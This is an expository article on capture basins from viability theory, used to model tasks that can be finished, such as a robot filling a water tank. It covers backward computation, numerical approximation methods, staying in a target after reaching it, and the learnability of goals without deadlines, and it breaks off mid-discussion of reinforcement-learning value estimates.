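# Capture basins as models of tasks that can be completed

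## What is a completable task, and what is a capture basin?

A capture basin is the set of starting states from which some course of action brings a system to a chosen target in finite time without breaking any constraint along the way. The term comes from viability theory, a branch of control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time. Capture basins can also be used to describe precisely the goals that an agent can finish.

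A robot told to "fill the tank" with water can finish the task, because once the tank is full, pouring in more doesn't help. If it is told to "gather as much water as possible" instead, it never reaches such a point, because there is always another litre somewhere that would improve the result.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the alignment of advanced AI, uses the word "task" for a goal, or a subgoal within a larger one, that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. Filling the tank is a task in this sense. Gathering water is not, because whatever an agent gathers with limited effort, it could have gathered more with a bigger effort. Yudkowsky's own example of a goal that is not a task is making as many paperclips as possible. That goal covers every paperclip anywhere in space and future time, and more effort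 always serves it better, up to the most that the agent can exert.

Philosophers have long drawn a similar distinction. Aristotle separated processes such as building a house, which are incomplete until the house stands, from activities such as seeing, which are complete at every moment. Zeno Vendler similarly pointed out in 1957 that someone who sets out to run a mile and gives up halfway has run, but has not run a mile. More recently, Kieran Setiya has borrowed the linguists' words "telic" and "atelic" for activities with and without an end point, and has worried about lives made up mostly of telic ones, since each success ends something that gave the life meaning. Gathering as much water as possible does not fit neatly into either category. It has an aim, as building a house does, so it is not complete at every moment the way strolling is. But unless the water runs out, there is no moment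 at which the gatherer has achieved that aim.

### The tank as a control problem

Suppose the tank holds ten litres. At each step the robot can pour in two litres, pour in three, or wait. Its task is to get nine or ten litres into the tank in at most four pours, without overflowing it.

The state of a system is everything about it at one moment that affects what it can do next. For the tank, the state is two numbers, the litres in it and the pours left. The water level alone isn't enough, because the robot can complete the task from an empty tank with four pours left but not with two, which add at most six litres. The control is the robot's choice at each step, and a trajectory is the sequence of states that a series of choices produces. The constraint set, K, contains the states the system is allowed to be in, which here are those with zero to ten litres in the tank and at least zero pours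 left. The target set, C, contains the states in K that count as success, which here are those with nine or ten litres and any number of pours left.

A state x then belongs to the capture basin of C in K if some control brings the system from x into C at a finite time t, with the state in K at every earlier moment. In symbols:

Capt(K, C) = { x ∈ K : for some control and some finite t ≥ 0, x(t) ∈ C and x(s) ∈ K for all s < t }

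where x(t) is the state at time t of a system that started at x and followed that control. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, give the definition in almost this form. Since t may be zero, a state already in the target belongs to the basin too.

Requiring the target C to lie inside the constraint set K prevents a task from counting as completed when its last step breaks a constraint. Suppose an engineer writes the target for a ten-litre tank as "at least nine litres" and forgets the upper limit. A robot then pours three litres into the tank when it already holds eight. The tank was within bounds until that last step, and the total of eleven litres meets the target, so the task counts as completed even though a litre has spilled. *Viability and Capturability* (Aubin, 2011) rules this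 out in two ways, by requiring the target to be a subset of the constraint set and by imposing the constraint at the moment of arrival as well as before it.

Whether a state is in the capture basin has little to do with how near it is to the target. *Capture Basin Approximation using Interval Analysis* (Lhommeau, Jaulin and Hardouin, 2011) illustrates its method with a standard test problem, a car whose engine is too weak for the hill it is on. Even at full throttle, the car cannot climb straight to a target on the other side. It has to drive away from the target first, part of the way up the opposite slope, and come back with enough momentum to carry it over. The car's state therefore has to include its speed as well as its position, and a controller that required every step to bring the car closer to the target would never get it there.

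Kittel and colleagues require only that the target be reached in finite time, however long, so membership of the basin guarantees that the task can be completed but sets no deadline. Aubin (1999), in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, defines a stricter basin for each time limit T, made up of the states that can reach the target by T. The ordinary basin is the union of these over all values of T. Aubin and Lesne, in *Constructing and exploring wells of energy landscapes*, instead put the limit into the state. They add a coordinate that decreases at a steady rate and must be zero on arrival, which fixes the arrival time exactly. The tank's count of remaining pours is also a limit built into the state, but it limits the number of pours rather than the time, so the robot can wait any length of time between them.

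Treating one of Yudkowsky's tasks as a target with a capture basin is an inference. His definition makes no use of viability theory, and the viability theorists were thinking about organisms, fisheries and markets. The two ideas fit well in how they treat success, because a state is either in C or outside it, and ten litres is no more of a success than nine. But the definition of a capture basin includes no limits on space, time or effort beyond the word "finite", so whoever sets the problem has to add them, as with the four pours here.

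### Reaching and staying

Viability theory has a second central object, and it is the older concern of the field. The viability kernel of K is the set of states from which some control keeps the system in K forever:

Viab(K) = { x ∈ K : for some control, x(s) ∈ K for all s ≥ 0 }

The viability kernel is defined without a target. For the tank, it is all of K, because the robot can always wait. A robot with an empty tank and two pours left is in the kernel, since it can avoid an overflow forever, but it is outside the capture basin because it can never fill the tank past six litres.

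The capture basin can also be larger than the viability kernel. In a variant of the example, the robot has an endless supply of water and must pour two or three litres at every step. Even if it pours only two litres each time, an empty tank overflows on the sixth pour. The robot therefore can't keep the tank from overflowing forever, whatever the starting level, so the viability kernel is empty. Aubin calls a constraint set of this kind a repeller. Yet the capture basin contains every level from zero to ten, because the robot can reach the target from each of them, even though it can't stay there. From zero, for example, three pours of three litres reach nine.

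Kittel and colleagues state the condition under which this cannot happen. If the target lies in K and the system can stay in it forever after arriving, then every state in the capture basin is also in the viability kernel, because the system can go to the target and stay there. What the system can do after arrival therefore affects how the two sets are related, but it is not part of the definition of the basin.

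In practice people often want both. *Dynamic Decision Modeling for Viable Short and Long Term Production Policies* (Bouhmady, Serhani and Raissi, 2025) models a manufacturer whose output and stock must each stay between a lower and an upper limit. Too little output raises the cost per unit, and warehouse space is limited. In the short term, product quality is fixed, and the firm adjusts price and advertising to try to reach a corner of the permitted region where output and stock are both high. The capture basin is the set of starting levels from which it can get there without breaching a limit. Over the long term, quality changes too and the firm has to stay within the limits indefinitely, so the relevant set is the viability kernel. The short-term problem resembles the tank's, since success means reaching a band near the top of the permitted range without overshooting the top.

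### Where the ideas come from

The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed viability theory from the late 1970s. *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) dates its beginning to 1976, with the translation into mathematics of the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. Chance became a differential inclusion, x′(t) ∈ F(x(t)). An ordinary differential equation fixes one velocity at each state, whereas an inclusion allows a set of velocities, so many trajectories can leave the same point. Necessity became the requirement that the state stay in a set K at every moment, written x(t) ∈ K.

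Viability theory was motivated by biology and the social sciences. Aubin and colleagues argue that the purpose of complex organizations and networks is to adapt to their environment. Optimal control scores trajectories and selects the best, while viability theory can select trajectories that satisfy the constraints without ranking them. Aubin and colleagues also apply the theory to engineering, including a capture basin for landing an aircraft.

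*Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory* (Aubin and Cellina, 1982) already used the name "viability theory". Aubin's *Viability Theory* (1991) was the first book-length treatment under that title, and the 2011 volume serves as its second edition. Aubin also published a journal article, *Viability Kernels and Capture Basins of Sets Under Differential Inclusions* (2001). A conference paper with the same title (Aubin, 2002) characterized viability kernels and capture basins as the only closed sets between the target and the constraint set that meet certain conditions on the directions in which the system can move. It used a method that Hélène Frankowska had devised for optimal control.

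The term "capture basin" has changed meaning since the older texts. In his 1999 lecture notes, Aubin used it for the states that can reach the target by any route, and used "viable-capture basin" for the states that can reach it while satisfying the constraints. By the 2011 book, "capture basin" meant the second set, and that is the usual sense now.

### Some control, or every control

A state is in the capture basin if at least one control succeeds from it. A competent agent can reach the target from such a state, but a careless one may still fail.

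Suppose the robot never waits, and stops as soon as the tank holds nine or ten litres. If the tank starts empty and the robot has four pours, it can follow fifteen different sequences, and eleven of them end in the target. Three others reach eight litres and then overflow the tank with a three-litre pour. The last sequence pours two litres every time and ends at eight litres with no pours left. With only three pours, the empty tank is still in the basin, but only one of the eight possible sequences reaches the target, which is to pour three litres every time.

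So a robot needs to know more than that its starting state is a good one. It needs to know which actions to avoid along the way. Aubin's device for this is the regulation map, which lists for each state the actions after which the system can still either remain in K forever or reach the target without leaving K. Aubin warns that a system running without the map may leave the constraint set quickly, even from a good start. With the tank at eight litres and one pour left, the map rules out pouring three. It permits pouring two, and it also permits waiting, now and at every later step, because a robot that waits forever never breaks the constraint. Following the map keeps the floor dry, then, but to fill the tank the robot also has to choose actions that make progress. (Working backwards from the target shows which ones do.)

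Aubin uses the term "absorption basin of C in K" for the set of states from which every trajectory reaches the target in finite time and stays in K until it does. The formula is the same as for the capture basin, with "for every control" in place of "for some control". The two sets coincide when only one trajectory leaves each state. Otherwise the absorption basin can be much smaller. For the tank as first described, it contains only the target, because from any other state the robot might wait forever.

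If the robot may not wait while it is short of the target, the capture basin contains the target and one other level, seven litres. At seven, with at least one pour left, the robot cannot fail, because pouring two litres makes nine and pouring three makes ten. It might reach eleven from six by pouring two and then three, or from eight by pouring three. Every level below six is also unsafe, because from each one some sequence of pours misses seven and ends in an overflow or with the robot out of pours.

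An agent that controls its own pours can plan around the bad sequences. The absorption basin matters more when something else determines which trajectory the system follows. Aubin uses the word "tyches" for influences that no actor controls and that follow no statistical regularity, and gives them as one reason for studying sets defined by all trajectories. Suppose a worn valve, rather than the robot, now determines whether each pour delivers two litres or three. The empty tank with four pours is still in the capture basin, but this now means only that the robot may reach the target. Success is guaranteed only if the tank is at seven litres or already in the target, and the robot cannot ensure that it gets to either from empty.

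## How is a capture basin worked out?

The standard way to find a capture basin is to start from the target and work backwards. Take the target as the first set, C(0). Add every state in K from which a single action leads into C(0), and call the enlarged set C(1). Then add every state in K from which a single action leads into C(1), and carry on until a round adds nothing new. The result is the capture basin. In symbols, each round is

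C(n+1) = K ∩ (C(n) ∪ Pre(C(n)))

where Pre(C(n)) is the set of states from which one action leads into C(n). Aubin and Lesne call this the Saint-Pierre capture basin algorithm, after Patrick Saint-Pierre, one of Aubin's collaborators. If there are infinitely many states the rounds may never stop, but the sets still converge to the basin.

For the tank, the target is nine or ten litres. Pouring three litres into a tank that holds six makes nine, either pour works from seven, and pouring two works from eight. The first round therefore adds levels 6, 7 and 8, as long as the robot has at least one pour left. The second round adds levels 3, 4 and 5 with at least two pours left, and the third adds 0, 1 and 2 with at least three. The fourth round adds nothing, so the calculation is finished. (Waiting never adds a state, because it leads back to the state the robot was already in.)

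With two pours left, the lowest level in the basin is three litres. If we count in whole litres and consider zero to four pours left, K contains 55 states, and 37 of them are in the basin.

The calculation never follows a whole sequence of pours from start to finish. This saves little work with four pours, but a great deal with more. For example, a hundred-litre tank and a limit of forty pours give 4,141 states, which a computer can work through almost instantly, whereas there are over a trillion ways to choose between two and three litres forty times.

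### A set of permitted actions

The same calculation shows what the robot may do at each state. Aubin and Lesne's rule for a system with a fixed number of steps left is that the next state must be reachable in one step and lie in the basin for one step fewer. For the tank, a pour is permitted if the new level is in the basin for one pour fewer.

| Pours left | Levels in the basin | Only three litres works | Either pour works | Only two litres works |
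|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9–10 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 6–10 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 3–10 | 3 | 4–7 | 8 |
| 3 | 0–10 | 0 | 1–7 | 8 |
| 4 | 0–10 | – | 0–7 | 8 |

At seven litres with one pour left, both pours succeed, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer ten litres to nine. At eight litres, only the two-litre pour succeeds. In most of the other states the robot has a free choice and could toss a coin. Starting from an empty tank with four pours, it would always follow one of the eleven successful sequences. The table excludes the pour that causes each of the four failures, which is a three-litre pour at eight litres in three of them and a two-litre pour at six litres with one pour left in the fourth.

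A robot that keeps choosing from the table will reach the target, because the table lists only pours and each pour uses up one of the four. Aubin's regulation map, by contrast, would let the robot wait forever.

### When the state changes continuously

Suppose the robot fills the tank from a tap instead. It can set the flow anywhere from zero to three litres a minute, and it has four minutes. The level now changes continuously, so we can't step back one action at a time and need a condition on velocities. At every state in the basin outside the target, at least one available velocity must point into the basin or along its edge.

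The state consists of the level, x, and the minutes left, τ. At full flow the robot can add 3τ litres in the time left, so it can reach nine litres if x + 3τ is at least 9. The edge of the basin is the line where x + 3τ equals exactly 9, such as an empty tank with three minutes left. If the robot runs the tap at full flow from there, the level rises by three litres each minute, so the sum stays at 9 and the state moves along the edge until it reaches the target. At any slower flow the sum drops below 9, and the state leaves the basin and cannot return. Inside the basin, away from the edge, the robot can use any flow for a while, or none.

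Aubin and Lesne state the general theorem that the capture basin is the largest closed set that contains the target, lies inside K and meets the velocity condition at every state outside the target. A velocity counts as pointing into a set or along its edge if there are arbitrarily short steps, in directions arbitrarily close to it, that end inside the set.

The theorem needs several assumptions. The target and the constraint set must include their own edges, so "more than nine litres" is ruled out because it excludes exactly nine. The system's speed must grow no faster than in proportion to its distance from the origin, so that it cannot reach infinity in a finite time. If two velocities are available at a state, every mixture of them must be available too. A tap with only "off" and "full" settings fails this condition, though switching quickly between the two comes close to any flow in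 between. The available velocities must also meet a continuity requirement. If a series of states approaches a limit, and velocities available at those states also approach a limit, the limiting velocity must be available at the limiting state.

The last assumption is that the system cannot stay in K forever without reaching the target. The tap problem satisfies this assumption because time runs out whatever the robot does, but the original tank problem does not, because the robot can wait. Testing only whether the system can remain in the set would therefore include an empty tank with two pours left, although the robot can never complete the task from there. The backward calculation avoids this error because it starts from the target and adds a state only after finding a way to reach the target from it.

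If the available velocities also change gradually enough from one state to the next, Aubin and Lesne can add a second condition about motion backwards in time. The basin is then the only closed set that meets both.

### Computing a basin

The tank was easy to work out because it always held a whole number of litres. If the level can be any number, it can be 8.5 litres, and the task can't be completed from there because even the smaller pour takes the tank to 10.5 litres. Every level strictly between eight and nine is outside the basin for the same reason, however many pours are left. Someone who calculated only with whole litres would find that eight and nine are both in the basin (given a pour left) and might well assume that everything between them is too.

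Computer methods for continuous systems have the same difficulty, because they can check only finitely many points. One remedy is to compute two sets, an inner one that lies inside the true basin and an outer one that contains it. *Inner and Outer Approximation of Capture Basin Using Interval Analysis* (Lhommeau, Jaulin and Hardouin, 2007) presents a way to do this with interval arithmetic, which calculates with whole ranges of numbers. *Guaranteed Characterization of Capture Basins of Nonlinear State-Space Systems* (Delanoue, Jaulin and colleagues) describes the algorithm step by step.

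In the tank example, suppose at least one pour is left. The algorithm treats all the levels from 7 to 8 as one box. Adding two litres gives 9 to 10, which is in the target, so the entire box is in the basin. The box from 8.2 to 8.8 becomes 10.2 to 10.8 after the smaller pour, which overflows the tank, and the larger pour overflows it too, so the entire box is outside. The box from 7.5 to 8.5 is only partly inside, so the algorithm cuts it in half and tests each half. It keeps cutting until the undecided boxes are narrower than a chosen width. A thin undecided box containing level 8 always remains. The inner set consists of the boxes that are certainly inside, and the outer set adds the undecided ones.

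Delanoue and colleagues tested their algorithm on a classic problem from the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, in which a boat has to reach an island in a river with a strong current. The river is 16 units long and 8 wide, and the island is a disc of radius 1 in the middle. The boat can sail in any direction at a speed of up to 0.8, but the current far from the island runs at about 1, so a boat there always drifts downstream. Most of the basin is therefore upstream of the island. The basin also includes a small patch just behind the island, where the current is weaker. Their formula for the current implies that a boat directly downstream can reach the island only if it starts within about 2.2 units of the island's centre.

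A second method uses machine learning. Chapel and Deffuant, in *Inner and Outer Capture Basin Approximation with Support Vector Machines*, lay a grid of points over K and run the backward calculation in short time steps. At each step, they label each grid point according to whether some control takes it into the previous step's set. They then train a support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary between two classes of labelled points, to turn the labels into a smooth region. The inner approximation requires the control to take the point inside the previous set by some margin, while the outer one also accepts points that miss the set by less than a margin. Both margins depend on the grid spacing and on how far apart two neighbouring points can drift in one step.

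Chapel and Deffuant also use the regions to steer the system. At each time step, they choose controls that bring it into the region for one fewer step, which approximates the quickest route. In their version of the boat problem, a boat steered with the inner regions is sure to reach the island, while one steered with the outer regions might not. These guarantees depend on the learned boundary staying close enough to the labelled points. Chapel and Deffuant could usually find settings that kept it close enough, but they had no proof that such settings always exist.

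The third method turns the question into an equation. Bouhmady and colleagues, in their model of a manufacturer's output and stock, give each possible plan a score made from two distances. The first is the distance from the target at the end of the period, and the second is the furthest that the firm strays outside its limits along the way. Both are negative when the firm is inside the relevant set. The plan's score is the larger of the two, so a plan succeeds exactly when its score is zero or less. The value v of a starting state is the lowest score that any plan can achieve from it:

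v(t, y) = inf over controls of max( v₀(x(T)), sup g(x(s)) )

Here y is the state at time t, T is the end of the period, v₀ measures distance from the target, g measures distance outside the limits, and s runs over the times between t and T. The capture basin consists of the states where v is at most zero. Bouhmady and colleagues prove that v is the only continuous solution, in a suitable generalized sense, of a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. This partial differential equation describes how v changes over time and from state to state, and a computer can solve it on a grid.

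In their short-term example, output and stock must each stay between 1 and 4, and the target is for both to be between 3 and 4 after one unit of time. A simulated firm that started with both at 2.5 reached the target. The grid had 1,025 points along each variable, or just over a million in all. The researchers repeated the calculation on coarser grids and measured the error relative to this one. It was 0.90 with 65 points per variable, 0.074 with 129 and 0.011 with 513. The results therefore change less as the grid gets finer, but comparing grids with each other cannot show how far the finest grid's result is from the true basin.

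Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) point out in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* that the usual grid solvers become exact only as the grid spacing shrinks to zero. On any actual grid, the computed set may be too large in some places and too small in others. For systems that move in discrete steps, they instead calculate all the cells that the system might land in from anywhere in a given cell. This gives them a lower and an upper bound on the value, and they split the cells that the bounds leave undecided. To check the results, they simulated a simple car from one random starting point in each of the 983,988 cells that their method had certified, and every run reached the target safely.

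### Why extra variables are so expensive

The amount of computation all these methods need depends heavily on the number of state variables. A grid with m points along each of d variables has m^d points. Chapel and Deffuant used 41 points per variable for the boat, which has two coordinates, giving a grid of 1,681 points. With six variables, the same spacing would take about 4.75 billion points. Cutting boxes in half has the same drawback, and Delanoue and colleagues say that the computation their algorithm needs is exponential in the number of variables.

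Tabbara and colleagues ran into this limit on a laptop with 18 gigabytes of memory. On examples with two to four variables, their method settled the status of 88 to 98 per cent of the state space, and the four-variable case took about half an hour. With five variables (a vehicle's position, heading, speed and steering angle), the program had settled only 11.5 per cent after eight rounds of splitting, and it ran out of memory during the ninth.

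Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, wrote a solver for graphics processors that handles a four-variable pursuit problem, with 31 points per variable, in 16 milliseconds. That is fast enough for a robot to recompute the answer as it moves. With 51 points per variable, it takes 0.22 seconds. But the work still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Weekly and Bayen say they "only move the constants". With ten variables, even the coarser grid would have about 820 trillion cells, and storing one four-byte number for each would take more than three petabytes.

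Sometimes the problem splits into smaller ones. Suppose a robot has ten tanks to fill and forty pours to share among them. Pouring into one tank doesn't affect the others, so each tank needs a minimum of zero, one, two or three pours, depending only on its own level. The robot can fill them all if those minimums add up to no more than the pours it has left. This avoids listing every combination of levels and remaining pours, which would give just over a trillion states. The shortcut would fail if the tanks were connected by pipes.

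Weekly and Bayen use a similar trick in a simulation of six drones fighting wildfires in shifting wind. They work out which places each drone can reach within ten minutes. This is the capture problem, except that the calculation starts from the drone's position instead of the target. The positions of six drones make twelve variables, but because the drones are identical and do not get in one another's way, a single two-variable calculation finds which drone can reach each place first, in 4 milliseconds. If no drone can reach a fire in time, the system sends none until the wind changes or a drone moves to a better position.

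When a problem doesn't split, researchers often replace the grid with a neural network, whose size does not have to grow exponentially with the number of variables. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports accurate results on test problems with up to 80 variables. The method still works backwards, training a network on the last stretch of time, freezing it, and using it as the end condition for the stretch before. Problems that combine a target with constraints can be particularly hard to learn. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026), which deals with spacecraft docking, explains that far from the boundary that matters, the standard training method gives the network almost no signal to learn from. To address this, it adds examples from simulated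 plans.

The network's answer is not guaranteed to be correct. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studies the closely related problem of finding the states from which a system can be forced into a crash. A trained network never fits the equation perfectly, and the usual training penalizes errors in both directions equally, so the network may label a dangerous state as safe. The same kind of error in a capture basin would include a state from which the agent cannot finish. *ConDR* trains its network to err towards labelling safe states as dangerous. On systems with up to 13 variables, the network mislabelled fewer dangerous states than the two methods it was compared with. A full guarantee would need a limit on the network's error at every state, and a finite number of test points can support such a limit only with some probability.

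### Tasks in the open world

A robot filling a tank in someone's kitchen faces a problem with far more than two state variables, since the hose might kink or somebody else might turn on another tap and reduce the pressure. No grid could cover them all. The backward calculation also requires knowing what each action does, and in a kitchen nobody knows this exactly. Even in the manufacturer's two-variable problem, the basin depends on guesses about customers. It shrank when Bouhmady and colleagues assumed that customers were more sensitive to price.

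In practice, a designer has to choose a small model that leaves out most of the world, and a basin computed from it is reliable only as long as what it omits doesn't interfere. This is an inference from the numerical work, mostly on vehicles and other systems with known equations, but it applies to any agent that acts in a setting nobody has fully described.

An agent can start a task without working out the whole basin. It only needs to know that its current state is inside, and one working plan proves that. For example, pouring three litres three times shows that an empty tank with three pours left is in the basin, so the robot doesn't have to check the other 54 states. Proving that a state is outside is harder, because it means ruling out every plan. Relying on a single plan also means that if the first pour delivers two litres instead of three, the robot has to work out again whether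 it can still finish. In this case it can't, because two litres with two pours left is outside the basin.

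## When is the task complete, and what happens then?

A robot that chooses from the table of permitted pours ends up with nine or ten litres in the tank, and the table has no entries for those levels. The general theory has the same gap. Aubin defines the regulation map only at states outside the target, and a capture basin requires the system to satisfy the constraint only until it reaches the target. If the robot pours three litres three times, reaches nine, and then adds two more on its fourth pour, the tank overflows. The sequence still counts as a success because it reached the target before it broke the constraint.

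Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) give engineers the same warning in *Fossil 2.0*. Their software constructs proofs that a controlled system meets a specification, such as reaching a goal while avoiding an unsafe region. They point out that a system can meet this specification, then leave the goal and enter the unsafe region. "Fill the tank and then stop" is therefore a stronger requirement than "fill the tank", and a designer has to specify the stopping separately.

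### Three meanings of "stop"

"Stop" might mean that the process ends, for example when someone unplugs the robot and carries the tank away as soon as it holds nine litres. It might mean that the robot does nothing more while everything around it continues. Or it might mean that the robot keeps the tank full from then on.

The original tank stays full if nothing is done, but a moving vehicle can leave its target after reaching it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems* (Chenevert, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of an air taxi flying to a drop-off point in a city, and of a tractor that has to pull alongside a moving combine harvester and stay there while the harvester unloads. Controllers trained only to reach the target safely did so in 98.9 per cent of the taxi runs and all of the tractor runs. But the taxi never stayed in the target, and the tractor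 stayed in only 73.5 per cent of its runs. The target restricted the vehicle's position but not its speed, so the vehicles arrived as fast as they could. In one example, the tractor began to brake only in the middle of the target.

Chenevert and colleagues therefore find the part of the target in which the vehicle can stay despite any disturbance up to a given size, then use that smaller region as the target of an ordinary reach-avoid problem. They prove that the vehicle can reach the original target and stay there from exactly the states from which it can reach the smaller region. One controller drives the vehicle to the smaller region, and another takes over on arrival. With these controllers, the taxi reached its target and stayed there in 93 per cent of runs, and the tractor did so in 99.3 per cent.

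A target is viable if the system can remain in it once it has arrived. Kittel and colleagues assume a viable target when they place the capture basin inside the viability kernel of K. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin (2016), in *Computing an Inner and an Outer Approximation of the Viability Kernel*, reach the same conclusion from a weaker assumption. After arriving, the system has to be able to stay in K, but not necessarily in the target. It can then follow one control until it arrives and another afterwards, much as the taxi does. In symbols:

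if C ⊆ Viab(K), then Capt(K, C) ⊆ Viab(K)

So reaching such a target doesn't force the system to break a constraint later, but the system may still be unable to stay there.

### A tank that leaks

Suppose the tank loses one litre at the start of each step, unless it is already empty, and the robot then pours or waits. If the robot waits at ten litres, the level drops to nine. If it pours two litres at nine, the level returns to ten, because one litre leaks out before the two go in. Any other choice at these levels either overflows the tank or lets it fall to eight. To keep the tank full, the robot has to alternate between waiting and pouring two litres forever.

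With an endless supply of water, the robot can keep the tank in the target forever, so the target is viable. With only n pours left, it can keep the tank there for at most 2n more steps if it starts from nine litres, or 2n + 1 if it starts from ten. An empty tank with four pours left is still in the capture basin, because the robot can pour three litres at each of the next four steps and bring the level to three, five, seven and then nine. That uses all four pours, and one step later the tank holds eight litres, which is below the target.

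The viability kernel is still all of K because a draining tank never overflows. Monnet and colleagues' result therefore applies even though the robot can't keep the tank full.

Edwards and colleagues' specification lets the designer choose how much of the result has to last. The system must reach a goal set and then remain in a final set that contains it. If the final set for the leaking tank is also nine to ten litres, the robot has to keep topping the tank up. If the final set is zero to ten litres, the robot can fill the tank once and leave it.

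Filling a tank and keeping it full also take different amounts of effort. Flåm, Hiriart-Urruty and Jourani (2009), in *Feasibility in Finite Time*, study systems that must enter a permitted set by a deadline and then stay in it. Outside the set, the corrective force must more than cancel whatever pushes the system away, and the excess determines how soon the system arrives. Inside the set, the force only needs to match the push. The leaking tank needs an average of one litre a step to hold its level, for as long as the requirement lasts, and more than that to raise it.

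"Fill the leaking tank and keep it full" is maintenance rather than a task in Yudkowsky's sense, because no bounded amount of effort completes it. An end date would make it a task. For instance, if a robot has to fill an empty tank and then keep it full for six steps, it needs seven pours, four to reach nine litres and three to top it up.

### By the deadline, or at the deadline

An ordinary capture basin requires the system to reach the target at some finite time, and Aubin's time-limited basins require it to do so by a time T. Mohajerin Esfahani, Chatterjee and Lygeros (2012), in *The Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problem and Set Characterization for Diffusions*, treat reaching the target by time T and being in it at time T as separate problems for systems with random disturbances.

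In one formulation, checking whether the system reaches the target by time T differs from checking whether it is in the target at T only in when the process stops. For the first check, the process stops when it enters the target or the forbidden set, or at T if it has entered neither. For the second, it stops before T only if it enters the forbidden set. A system that reaches the target early but is outside it at T passes the first check and fails the second.

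A leaking tank that contains ten litres, with one pour left, is already in the target, so the robot meets any deadline for reaching it. Suppose instead that the tank must be in the target exactly four steps from now. If the robot tops it up as soon as it drops to nine litres, the level goes from ten to nine, ten, nine and then eight, and the robot fails. If the robot lets the tank drain to seven over three steps and pours three litres at the fourth, the tank contains nine litres at the required time. If the tank must be in the target exactly five steps from now, no plan works, because the leak removes five litres and the robot can put back at most three.

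Someone who wanted the tank kept full wouldn't accept the successful plan, because it leaves the target and then returns to it. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) describes how to rule out such plans within the same framework. The designer still requires the system to be in the target at the deadline, and also forbids every state outside the target until then. This doesn't matter for the original tank, since a robot that fills it early can wait.

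### What a finite record can confirm

Linear temporal logic is a formal language for statements about infinite sequences of states. The formula F full means that the tank is full at some point, and G dry means that the floor is dry at every point. A third operator, U, stands for "until", so dry U full means that the tank is full at some point and the floor is dry until then. A trajectory must meet this condition to capture the target.

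Suppose a log of the tank's level reads zero, three, six, nine. If the gauge is accurate, the log proves that the robot has met the condition dry U full, and nothing that happens later can change that. No finite log can prove G dry, because a robot that has kept the floor dry for a million steps might flood it at the next. A log can only disprove G dry, by recording an overflow. Aubin notes the same limit on computer simulations, which cover a finite number of steps, with no guarantee that the number is large enough to show that a system will stay in K forever.

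Maintenance is even harder to check. The formula F G full means that from some point on, the tank is always full. If the water supply is endless, no finite log can prove or disprove this, because a full tank might drain later and an empty one might be refilled and kept full.

A task defined by a capture basin can therefore be known to be complete at a particular moment, but it may never be known to have failed. A robot standing beside an empty tank hasn't failed to fill it "at some point", however long it has stood there. A limit of four pours doesn't change this while the robot has pours left, but a deadline in steps does. If the deadline is four steps, a log of those steps is enough to determine whether the robot filled the tank in time without an overflow. Logicians call the formula for such a task finitary, which means that a record of some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine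 whether the formula is true.

### Learning a goal without a deadline

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an agent can learn a temporal-logic goal with a guarantee if and only if the goal is finitary. The agent doesn't know how its environment responds and has to find out by trying things. The guarantee, which has parameters ε and δ, is that after a limited number of trials, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent will have found a policy whose chance of success is within ε of the best possible. The limit may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but it has to hold in every environment.

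Their proof uses pairs of environments that are hard to tell apart. We can picture a robot with two unmarked buttons, one of which starts the water while the other breaks the pump for good. Each press takes effect only with a small probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. During training, the robot can reset everything and try again. If there is no deadline, a robot that knows the right button is certain to fill the tank eventually, however small p is, because it can keep pressing. A robot that doesn't know can only guess until it has seen a press take effect. The number of trials, N, therefore has to satisfy

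N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ at 0.1, the robot needs at least 16 trials if p is one in ten, 1,609 if it is one in a thousand, and about 1.6 million if it is one in a million. Because p is unknown, no number of trials chosen in advance is sure to be enough. When Yang and colleagues ran several existing learning algorithms on a problem of this kind, the number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

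A deadline removes the difficulty. Suppose the robot gets only a hundred presses. If p is one in a million, even the right button has only about a one in ten thousand chance of working within those presses, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the robot's chance of success. If p is large enough for the choice to matter, a manageable number of trials will show which button is the right one.

So it is easy to confirm that the goal "fill the tank at some point" has been completed, but no learning algorithm can guarantee near-optimal performance on it in every unknown environment. This worst-case result doesn't apply to a robot that already knows what its pours do, and even partial knowledge can help. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm that regains the guarantee if it is given the smallest transition probability in the environment. Another algorithm works within a time budget and reports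 the best ε it could achieve, though this may be 1, which guarantees nothing. Many others train the agent on a substitute goal with adjustable settings. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) explains that the best policy for the substitute becomes the best one for the original goal only in a limit that the settings can never reach.

For a designer who wants a guarantee and knows little about the environment, the simplest remedy is to set a deadline.

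### Terminal states

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, usually represents a finished task by ending the episode. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a software library that provides a standard interface for training environments and distinguishes two kinds of ending. An episode terminates when the agent reaches a state that ends it, typically because the task has succeeded or failed. It is truncated when time runs out, although it could have continued.

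The distinction matters because many learning algorithms judge an action partly by the value of the state it leads to, meaning the rewards the agent can expect from there on. A common estimate of an action's worth is

r + γV(s′)

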